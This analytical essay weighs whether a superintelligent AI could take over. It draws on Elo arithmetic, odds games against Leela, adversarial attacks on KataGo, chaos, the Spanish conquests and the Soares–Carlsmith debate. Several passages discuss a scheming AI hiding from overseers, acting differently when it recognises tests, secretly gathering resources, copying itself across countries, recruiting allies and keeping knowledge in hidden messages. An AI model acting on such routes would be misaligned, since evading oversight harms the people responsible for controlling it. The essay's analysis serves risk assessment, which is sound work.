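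### The arithmetic of rating gaps

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The last column of the table treats the expected score as the chance of winning a single game, with no draws and with every game independent.

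| Rating gap | Expected score | Chance of winning 100 games in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.91 | Less than 0.01% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 90% |

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal puts Stockfish 14's rating at about 3,549 and that of Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2,853. The Elo formula gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.98 against Carlsen. titotal estimates his own rating at about 1,100, which gives him one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish. He thinks his real chance is lower, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

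The formula assumes that one number can describe a player's skill and that only the difference between two players' numbers matters. So if A is a ten-to-one favorite over B, and B is a ten-to-one favorite over C, then A must be a hundred-to-one favorite over C. The formula also assumes that everyone plays the same game from an even start and that ratings stay accurate from one game to the next. Predictions for very large rating gaps are extrapolations, since nobody has recorded an average player's results over a million games against Stockfish, and titotal calls these estimates somewhat crude.

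Neither an AI nor humanity has a rating for world conquest, so nobody can say how many points ahead a superintelligence would be. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an informal essay, applies rating arithmetic to takeover anyway. It starts from the video game Dota 2, where a player who gains 1,500 rating points can raise their team's odds of winning from even to about three to one. A top player is about eight such steps above an average one, which gives odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to one. The essay concludes that an AI would need to be only slightly more reliable than its opponents to disempower them.

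But eight steps is not a slight advantage. In chess, a 50-point lead gives an expected score of 0.57. A small lead can still be decisive if a contest has many rounds and the total decides the winner. Someone who wins each independent round with probability 0.57 has about a 93% chance of winning most of 101 rounds. Competition between companies is somewhat like this, since a firm can survive many bad decisions. Hiding from overseers is more like the last column of the table, because one failure may be enough to expose the AI.

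### Playing without a queen

A chess game starts with equal pieces, but an AI that tried to take over would probably start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Chess players can study unequal starts through games at odds, in which the stronger player begins with one or more pieces missing.

titotal tried it against Stockfish. When the program played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it played without two bishops, he won two of four. A missing rook made much less difference, and he needed about 50 games to win one. He was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster and said that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal's answer is that he can beat a far superior opponent if he has an extra queen.

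He tried to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual piece values, he started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, a 50% advantage. Each exchange also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

Stockfish does not specialise in games like these, but the developers of Leela Chess Zero, another very strong program, have made versions that do. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run these versions, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. The table adds two events from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player has only a few minutes for the whole game in blitz,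 and even less in bullet.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| A queen, while its opponent plays without a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Leela lost 14–20 |
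| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drawn match |

Nakamura did unusually well to score two points at knight odds. According to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela, without a win. A few years earlier, in 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon won five of six games at knight odds against a different program, Komodo. The conditions were not identical, but the handicap that a program can overcome has clearly grown.

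It grew partly because the new versions are better at playing from behind. Kaufman explains that a player with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges, because it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. titotal, who was ahead, did the opposite and sought even exchanges. Statistics in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* suggest that a person needed a blitz rating of about 2,770 on the website Lichess to break even with the queen-odds version when the engine moved first. titotal, who easily beat Stockfish with an extra queen, is rated 1,200 there. Blitz must account for some of the difference, since it gives people little time to think.

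Time to think matters as much as pieces. Leela Chess Zero reports that in blitz at rook odds, Leela scored about 75% against top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2,714. In slower games, it estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even. If that is right, the Elo formula implies that Leela would score only about 14% against the same grandmasters in those games. An AI that thinks much faster than people would have a greater advantage over them in a conflict that moved quickly than in one that took months.

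An extra piece also helps strong players more than weak ones. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake. In Jerusalem, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some people who scored above 90% lost. If conflict with an AI is at all similar, how well armies and power stations protected people would depend on how well people used them.

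We can't tell from this how many queens humanity's advantage is worth. titotal thinks having 30% more people would not be enough, since generals have often won while heavily outnumbered. An intelligent player can also use secrets, new technology and betrayal, which chess doesn't allow. But he also thinks humanity's advantage could be enormous if people caught the AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and its opponents had all the world's armies.

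A reader fell back on the patience premise, replying that catching a deceptive AI is itself a contest of intelligence. The reply makes sense, but it moves the decisive contest to an earlier stage. If the AI gathers resources unnoticed, it starts the open conflict with only a small handicap. If people notice early and are suspicious enough to accept the loss, they can make an even exchange, as titotal did, for example by shutting down data centres that both they and the AI rely on.

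### Weaknesses that a record hides

Chess engines rarely lose to weaker players from an even start, but the strongest Go programs have done so repeatedly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

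The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats human professionals, but those professionals would easily beat the attacker. This cycle violates Elo's assumption that one number can describe a player's skill.

Fixing the weakness has been difficult. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that show the weakness, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same trick.

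A superintelligence could have similar blind spots even if it outperformed people at almost everything. Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that the attacking program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. People would not have thousands of chances to fight the same superintelligence. An AI with general intelligence might also notice that it was losing in a strange way and change its approach.

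Developers, however, have copies of their own models and can test them in simulated situations as often as they like. Most opponents in a war can't do this. Developers might find situations where a model reveals a plan or makes a disastrous mistake, though a scheming AI that recognised the tests could behave differently in them. An AI could likewise practise on copies of the software that people use to defend themselves, and the advantage goes to whoever can practise more on the other side's real defences.

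An opponent can also draw against Leela's odds versions by blocking the position. In the discussion below Kaufman's post, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was 2,082, posted three draws he had played against the rook-odds version in a single day. He locked the pawns together so that neither side could make progress, and in the longest game he spent most of 125 moves shifting his king between two squares. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that Leela usually allows a draw by repetition when it is far behind, so the draws partly reflect its settings. They also show that avoiding a loss can be much easier than winning. People could prevent a takeover without completely defeating the AI, but no rule would end the contest after a few repeated moves, so their defence would have to hold for as long as the AI could keep trying.

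### How far ahead planning helps

Even without blind spots, a brilliant planner might gain less from its intelligence in the real world than in chess. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI could far exceed people in many fields. But they argue that its advantage would be much larger in work that people can judge quickly, such as software or bridge design, than in strategies that take years to play out. In their view, the longer a plan runs and the more people it involves, the more it depends on things nobody can foresee, until a sophisticated forecast does no better than a rule of thumb.

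They also expect people to have AI tools, so they think the important question is whether an AI with its own long-term goals would beat people who used AI systems for short-term work. They imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the AI-run company would have a large advantage.

Chess offers some evidence against this. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since programs became much stronger. The human probably no longer adds anything. Barak and Edelman would reply that running a company differs from chess because one cannot go back to an earlier position and try another move, and because the other players are much harder to predict.

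Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from the test scores of Swedish men who took the army's entrance examination. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85, and members of parliament averaged 0.7. The executives scored lower than the doctors but earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman say, leaders should come from the top 0.1% on these tests.

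The evidence is weak. Medical schools select for high test scores, whereas companies also look for charm, energy and experience. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful skills would produce the same pattern. The scores also come from the ordinary human range, so we can't infer from them whether a mind far outside it would be better at strategy.

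Barak and Edelman give a more technical reason to expect AI to be weaker at long plans. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and learns from the reward at the end. If each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the sequences get longer. With a 5% chance at every step, only about 0.6% of attempts would get through 100 steps without reaching one (0.95¹⁰⁰). Reinforcement learning has become more widely useful since 2022, when they wrote that it had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train language models to write software and carry out long computer tasks. But programmers can reset a software task and test the result within minutes, which is impossible with a long-term plan.

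A commenter on their essay raised a different objection, that even if most elaborate strategies are useless, an AI would need only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage. This is a fair point, but the AI would still have to recognise the right strategy before trying it.

### Chaos and pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, offer a physical reason why some forecasts must fail. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and it grows at rate λ, then after time t it is

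ε × e^(λt)

The time until a forecast becomes useless therefore grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so even much more precise measurements extend the forecast very little. Weather simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Better computers and instruments can extend this range somewhat, but not indefinitely, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

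In Heninger's (2023) example of a pinball machine, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the bumper (5¹² is about 240 million). Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

AI Impacts uses chaos to dismiss one kind of takeover story, in which an AI says something to its guard, the guard speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and the resulting chain of events ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. No amount of intelligence could foresee such a chain. Parts of the human brain also appear to be chaotic, typically on timescales of less than a second. If so, even a perfect copy of someone's brain might soon behave differently from the original, and an AI could not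 simulate a person to find exactly the right words to control them.

But an AI does not need to predict people that precisely to influence them. The system that beat champion debaters at persuasion did not simulate anyone's brain. AI Impacts accepts that statistical forecasts of behaviour may still work, and uses pinball to show how skill could help despite chaos. A machine could react faster than a person, or hit the ball towards parts of the table where it bounces less.

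### Adapting instead of predicting

Several readers of Heninger's work generalized that reply. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* said that a good planner would make plans that did not depend on predicting the unpredictable. Another, on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that the more control someone has over an outcome, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit what a superintelligence could do but argues that these limits would not stop it from outsmarting humanity.

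If an error of one millimetre grows fivefold at every step, it reaches 625 millimetres after four steps. But if someone corrects it back to one millimetre after each step, it never exceeds five. Drivers don't need to know the exact position of every car before setting off, because they can see and steer as they go. Chaos is therefore a good objection only to plans that can't be adjusted along the way.

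An AI could also prepare for several outcomes at once, for instance by keeping copies of itself in different countries or finding more than one source of money. AI Impacts accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in a chaotic world. It doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrower AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. It thinks their argument shows that the difference in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

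But to correct a plan, an AI needs information about how it is going and some way to act on that information. An AI confined to a company's servers might have neither. If it had both, each correction would be another action that people could notice, and its opponents could adapt too. Making fewer corrections would make the plan easier to keep secret but more vulnerable to chaos. This tradeoff would matter less to an AI with a legitimate reason to act in the world every day, because its corrections could look like ordinary work.

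### When superior skill decides the outcome

Takeover shares some of the features that make Stockfish a safe bet but lacks others.

| Feature | A chess game against Stockfish | An attempted takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement beyond human skill | A great deal | Probably a great deal in hacking and research; perhaps little in long-range forecasting |
| Starting resources | Equal | Very unequal, unless the AI has already gathered its own |
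| Help for the weaker side | None | Other AI systems, if they are loyal |
| Time to respond | Set by a clock | Shorter if the AI acts through software, longer if it has to build things |
| Ways to change the game | None within the rules | Many for both sides, including shutting down computers |
| Effect of one bad mistake | The weaker side usually cannot recover | Either side might be unable to recover |
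| Past results | A long record of games | None |

The large room for improvement and the scarcity of second chances strengthen the argument. People who are confident that no AI could beat them because they can't see how it would are making the same mistake as a beginner who sees no threat on the board. Nakamura's losses also show that a player with a large advantage in pieces can feel safe and still lose.

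People's greater resources and their chance to change the game help them only if they discover the AI in time. Leela was guaranteed its turn in every game, whereas a misaligned AI would have to keep its computers running while people who might turn them off decided whether to trust it. The comparison with Stockfish would fit much better if the AI had already acquired its own computers, income and physical defences. If it was still on its developer's servers and the developer had become suspicious, it would be more like a brilliant player who has lost a queen and whose opponent can also stop the game.

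## Apes, conquistadors and clever humans as evidence

No AI has ever taken over the world, so any precedent has to come from elsewhere. Supporters of the takeover argument usually cite humanity's dominance over other animals, or the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Critics more often cite differences among people, since the cleverest are rarely in charge.

### Humans and other animals

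Bostrom begins his chapter on cognitive superpowers by claiming that humans owe their dominance to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. If a small difference gave one species power over all the others, a much larger one should give a superintelligence power over people.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects that brains had already grown far more before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Among living animals, a chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, a thousand times as much as a mouse's 0.4 grams, yet chimpanzees live in a few African forests and woodlands. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, little more than three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and people have cities and nuclear weapons. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people do to mice, but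 Davis asks whether it might compare more as an elephant does to a mouse.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that digital minds would have advantages much larger than any difference between an elephant and a mouse. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Such advantages would be hard for biology to evolve, so their absence in nature is no evidence that engineers can't build them. Davis had already said that running faster only saves time, because a slower machine can do the same work if people wait. MIRI replies that saving time is the ability to worry about. MIRI is right when there is a conflict, because a defence that arrives ten years late is useless.

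But MIRI's answer requires different evidence. Human neurons are not a million times faster than a chimpanzee's, and people cannot copy themselves. If an AI would win because of its speed and its copies, the evidence for that comes mainly from computer engineering, and the history of humans and apes adds little.

Davis's point also suggests that power doesn't rise smoothly with brain size. Large increases brought little until a small one brought a great deal, as if it had crossed a threshold. One commenter in the reading group on Bostrom's book thought that human intelligence is only just above the level a species needs to accumulate knowledge over generations. Still more intelligence would bring a similar jump in power only if there is another threshold higher up, and comparing humans with other animals can't show whether there is one, because no animal has been that intelligent.

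Apes also had no part in making humans, whereas people build AI systems and can prepare for trouble. Davis proposes fitting a robot with a hidden device that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. The device would be useless against an AI that had copied itself to other machines.

### Intelligence or culture

Grace questioned whether general intelligence was what made even humans powerful. People are powerful largely because they pass on what they learn, and in a comment on *Superintelligence 8* she argued that this ability might come from improvements specific to storing and communicating information. If so, human history suggests that better transmission of culture makes a species powerful. She suggested that transmission could be improved further by changes such as more bandwidth, better languages and better ways to store and find facts.

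Another commenter listed the main candidates for what made human culture possible. Terrence Deacon credits the ability to understand symbols. Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker emphasise recursion, the ability to put phrases or ideas inside others of the same kind. Michael Tomasello credits the ability to share goals and intentions. All three are mental abilities, so intelligence in a broad sense still matters, but none is the same as being better at solving problems in general.

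The last 20,000 years of history support Grace. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they lived by hunting and gathering, and one commenter considers their capabilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Somebody objected that people had already spread across most of the planet, which chimpanzees never did. That is true, but people did it with fire, clothing and stone tools, which each generation learned from the one before.

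The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If individual intelligence matters most, a single brilliant system on one computer might be enough for a takeover. If culture matters most, that system would be more like a brilliant person alone in a forest, and the risk would depend on how many AI systems there are and how well they share what they learn.

The cultural explanation is still worrying, because a language model learns from a large part of everything people have written and so starts with much of human culture. Its copies all start with the same knowledge, and they can read one another's notes far faster than people can teach each other. Many AIs working together might therefore overtake humanity even if each were no cleverer than a good scientist. MIRI lists copying and memory sharing among the ways AI could surpass people.

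On the other hand, people and other AI systems can read much of what AIs write, whereas chimpanzees can't read human books. Knowledge that everyone has gives no one an advantage, so to gain one over its overseers from shared learning, a group of misaligned AIs would have to keep some of it secret, either in hidden messages or in a form too complicated for people to follow. What one copy learns on the job reaches the others only if it writes the lesson down where they can find it or a developer trains it into a later version. Overseers who control those channels can slow this sharing or at least see it happening.

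In 2014, one participant in the discussion also doubted that better transmission would help AI much. He thought that more bandwidth and storage would come with time and money, and that AI needed better algorithms. AI systems have since improved a great deal through both better hardware and better algorithms.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Small groups of people have sometimes gained power over much larger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, uses three such cases to challenge the idea that an AI would need godlike technology to win because it would start with almost no resources. Kokotajlo is not a historian and took his figures from Wikipedia, though he later read several histories and did not change his mind.

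| Campaign | European force | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at landing; about 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | An empire of several million people; 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at the start | Some of the Inca generals, later a puppet emperor | An empire much bigger than the Aztec one |
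| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean ports, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Local rulers with grievances against their neighbours | Several rich states, some with more cannons than he had |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When a larger Spanish force arrived to arrest Cortés for leading an illegal expedition, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove him out and killed many of his men. He returned the next year with a huge army of local allies and took the city. The Spanish then broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor peace, ambushed his retinue when they met, and gave orders to the empire through him for months before murdering him.

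Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of why the conquistadors won. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country much better. He guesses that the conquerors also had more diplomatic and strategic skill, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for most of a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

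### Allies and disease

The table shows that a large force took Tenochtitlan. Only 0.5% to 1.2% of the attackers were Spanish, and the two sides may have been similar in size. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall denies that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarises his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples, who had their own political aims. The conquest was also slow, with Spain taking about forty years to complete its control of Peru and the last independent Maya city holding out until 1697.

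Disease also helped Cortés and Pizarro, though it played no part in Albuquerque's success. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found. In Mexico it killed the new Aztec ruler late in 1520, months before the final siege. Kokotajlo accepts that disease was probably part of the explanation in both places. But he points out that smallpox arrived in Mexico after Cortés had already held one emperor hostage and fled the capital, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard.

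The arithmetic supports Kokotajlo. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, so if disease had removed 90% of the city's strength, he would still have faced odds of a hundred to one. But a state that loses most of its people may lose far more than 90% of its strength, because command, harvests and supply also break down. Africa is also hard for him to explain. Disease there killed Europeans, and they conquered little of the interior before the late nineteenth century. This could mean that technology and experience were not enough unless disease also weakened the defenders, or only that they were not enough when disease was killing the invaders.

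Albuquerque is the best evidence that a small force could win without an epidemic, but he attempted less than the other two and had more support from home. He wanted to hold ports, which ships could supply. An AI that controlled a few important ports or data centres would be a serious problem, but it would not have taken over the world.

### Whether an AI could find allies

In the comments on Katja Grace's post on decisive strategic advantage, one reader objected that far more than a few hundred men conquered Mexico, because local rebels joined the Spanish in the mistaken belief that they would keep their privileges afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too. He imagined something like a third world war between human factions, in which an AI advised one of them on strategy and ended up in charge when the war was over.

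He develops this in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a leader persuades people to obey. The leader defeats one rival at a time, and each victory brings in allies for the next fight. Cortés's army grew from 500 men to something like 100,000 in about two years, doubling every three or four months on average. On this account, Christiano's demand that a project outproduce most of the world before it can dominate is too strict.

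Such growth helps only a leader who survives every stage. Growing from 500 to 100,000 takes between seven and eight doublings. If each carried a 10% risk of destruction, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of surviving eight would be about 43% (0.9⁸). Cortés came close to losing everything several times. Kokotajlo estimates that between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. He doesn't think he chose only the lucky cases, because the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas and both fell. Before he found the case of Albuquerque, he had also predicted that a third example would exist. But he was looking for a conqueror who had succeeded, so finding one is weaker evidence than a count of all attempts would be.

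The reply about allies is a good one, because governments and companies compete, and a losing side might accept help from almost anyone. An AI could also offer its help under another name. However, people today have read the history of the conquests and decades of warnings about AI takeover, while the peoples who joined Cortés had never seen what happened to Spain's allies. People may still make the bargain if they think the alternative is defeat, but an openly AI-led faction would find it harder to recruit than Cortés did. Its opponents could also use AI advisers.

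A reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why small, well-armed groups don't take over countries more often today, since many countries have internal conflicts to exploit. The reader suggested that there might not be enough to gain, or that other powers might punish the attempt. Punishment depends on outsiders who notice what is happening and are strong enough to respond, so it would protect people better against an early AI takeover attempt in one country than against an AI that had become influential in all the major powers.

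No conqueror has ever ruled the whole world. Someone in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk observed that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire reached roughly 110 million and split within a generation. Distance and language differences make a large empire hard to govern, and its members have less reason to stay united once their enemies are weak. Copies of an AI could communicate instantly and might share the same goals, so they could avoid some of these problems. Past conquests are therefore weak evidence about how far such a system could expand.

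### Whether the advantage was cognitive

Nothing in the three campaigns suggests that the Europeans were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Pizarro was illiterate, and the Aztecs had writing. Restall holds that the conquerors' methods were mostly standard after a century of Spanish and Portuguese expansion. They found a local ally and an interpreter, used violence as a display and seized the ruler in public. Their skill was then a product of culture, much like the knowledge that Grace thinks made humans powerful.

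Historians also disagree about the weapons. Restall gives most of the credit to the steel sword and little to guns or horses. In a review, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), the art historian Samuel Edgerton objects that Restall badly underrates horses, because the Aztecs and Incas had none and no effective defence against a mounted lancer. Edgerton also thinks the conquerors were unusually bold men who had grown up riding and fighting. Kokotajlo notes that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

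One commenter on the talk thought the Incas lost partly because they could not imagine that an invitation to talk might be a trap. The commenter called this a weak kind of cognitive uncontainability, since the Incas could have understood the trap if someone had explained it. Another replied that the Incas understood deception perfectly well and that the Spanish simply had more experience of first meetings with unfamiliar peoples.

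Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that an intelligence advantage might make up for this. The takeover argument depends on that claim, and the conquests don't show that it's true. A clever system might work out from books what Cortés learned in the field, or it might make the kind of mistake that only practice prevents. An AI could practice in simulations, but this would help only to the extent that they resemble a real takeover.

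He adds that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would then need less to win. This holds for his conclusion that small forces can sometimes win. But the lack of such an advantage would weaken the claim that superior intelligence wins, because the best-known victories of the few over the many would then have had other causes.

The conquests are therefore better evidence about starting resources than about intelligence. They show that a force can start with almost nothing and end in control if its opponents are divided and each success makes it stronger. They also suggest that an AI only moderately more capable than its opponents could win in favourable circumstances. This raises the estimate of s(g), the chance of success at capability gap g, when g is small, but it does not show that s(g) is close to 1 when g is large.

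### Clever people and powerful people

If intelligence brings power, the most powerful people should tend to be very intelligent. Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army tests. If those scores are normally distributed, about one man in five scores higher than the average chief executive in their figures, and about one in four scores higher than the average member of parliament.

So leaders are clearly above average in ability, but there are far more clever people than leaders. A simple model shows how weak the connection might be. Suppose that each person has some suitability for leadership, that ability on the test is one part of it, and that chief executives are the most suitable 0.1%. Their average suitability is then about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. In Sweden, their average test score was only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which in this model implies a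 correlation between ability and suitability of about 0.25 (0.85 / 3.4).

With a correlation of 0.25, someone who was average in every other respect would need to be about 12 standard deviations above the mean in cleverness to reach the top 0.1% in suitability. The cleverest of eight billion people would be only a little more than 6 above, so nobody could reach the top through cleverness alone, even though more of it always helped. An AI might be far enough outside the human range to get there. Barak and Edelman's evidence is therefore compatible with the claim that a vastly superior mind would gain great power.

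But the model's conclusion depends on the assumption that the benefit of extra ability stays the same far beyond anyone who has ever taken the test. The benefit might shrink, as in tic-tac-toe, or grow after some threshold. MIRI quotes Bostrom, who imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and says we would have no idea what it could do, since it might only be extraordinarily good at intelligence tests.

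Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, observes that the difference in intelligence between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse. Davis calls this true and important. If it is, studies of people cover only a very small part of the range of intelligence. A few kilograms make little difference to who wins among heavyweight boxers, but any of them would beat a child. Differences in intelligence could likewise matter little between two politicians and a great deal between people and a superintelligence.

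Test scores also omit many of the skills a leader needs. Charm, judgement of character and the ability to negotiate are cognitive skills in Bostrom's sense, and an AI could in principle exceed people at all of them, which would give it several advantages that clever people often lack. Intelligence is less help in gaining legitimacy, which is why a minister can give orders to far more intelligent physicists. Most physicists accept this arrangement, but a misaligned AI might only pretend to accept it.

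The narrow range of human intelligence matters least for the boldest version of the takeover claim, that an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity. Such an AI would fall within the range the Swedish tests cover, where cleverness alone rarely takes anyone to the top, so it would have to rely on its speed and on copies of itself.

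## Whether thinking can replace experiments, materials and machines

Speed and copying would let an AI do an enormous amount of thinking, but thinking alone does not build a laboratory or run a power station. The conversion premise implies that a sufficiently intelligent AI could still get what it needed from the physical world. Carlsmith takes seriously the idea that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, but he is less sure than Nate Soares that it could quickly produce a decisive advantage. They discuss why in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

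### Soares's three claims

Soares distinguishes sharply between an AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market and one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. He makes three claims about how an AI could become that dangerous.

1. Cognition is the bottleneck. What an AI lacks before it has a decisive strategic advantage is very likely deep, high-quality thinking. His main example is nanotechnology, here meaning machines built molecule by molecule. Ribosomes, the parts of living cells that assemble proteins, prove that molecular factories can exist. Soares thinks that a mind that had mastered protein folding could use them to build far more than cells do.
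2. The physical means are for sale. An AI can get money anonymously and hire people online to do physical tasks, including laboratory work, without meeting them.
3. Capability jumps when understanding is complete. An AI that is 90% of the way to understanding how its machines will behave does not get machines with 90% of the effect.

If all three claims are right, an AI might own no unusual equipment and do nothing alarming until it had worked something out. It would then need only some money and a few hired workers. Rob Bensinger, who summarised several of Soares's replies, reports that Soares considers the case for such an advantage "pretty open-and-shut".

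Soares adds that physics is full of tricks that people can exploit, such as electric power and nuclear fission. But people needed experiments to find them. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938 because an experiment on uranium gave an unexpected result. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested four years earlier that a nucleus might break into large pieces, so better thinkers might have discovered fission sooner. But hardly anyone took her suggestion seriously until there were measurements to support it.

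Ribosomes prove that a molecular factory is possible, but evolution produced them by trial and error on a vast scale. They don't show that anyone could design a very different one mostly by thinking.

### Unfinished designs

Arithmetic supports the claim about sudden jumps. Suppose a machine has 50 parts and works only if every part is right. If the designer gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, the machine works with probability p⁵⁰.

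| Chance of getting each part right | Chance that the machine works |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A fairly small improvement in understanding can thus turn a hopeless design into a reliable one.

Carlsmith replies that technologies usually improve gradually. Flying is sharply different from not flying, but the first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, went only a few hundred feet, and it took time to reach the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. Microsoft Word also got better one version at a time. He thinks that someone who could almost build nanotechnology could probably do impressive things with it. Soares grants this, but says that an almost finished molecular factory would not let anyone "90%-save the world". He was thinking of people using nanotechnology to stop dangerous AI, but the same would apply to an AI trying to take over.

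Carlsmith describes how a technology develops, whereas Soares describes what a plan to defeat everyone at once would require. Such a plan does need a finished tool. But aircraft designers got across the Atlantic by building and testing many worse aircraft, where anyone could watch. An AI that had to work through poor versions of its machines would leave failures and unusual orders for people to notice. The jump that Soares expects would help an AI surprise people only if the AI could get nearly every part right before building anything.

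Soares also says that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith finds this more convincing. He thinks a model ten times larger than the last might think much better, and that developers might cross that gap quickly. This is a good reason to expect jumps in what AIs can work out, but they would still have to build what they designed.

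### Takeover without nanotechnology

Nanotechnology and biotechnology seem uniquely scary to Carlsmith when he tries to imagine how an AI could gain a decisive advantage, especially if it also has almost unlimited hacking ability. Without them, an AI might rely on persuasion, earn a great deal of money or seize conventional weapons and infrastructure, but he finds these routes less convincing, particularly if the AI can't hack into everything. He adds that the largest source of danger may be things nobody can think of yet.

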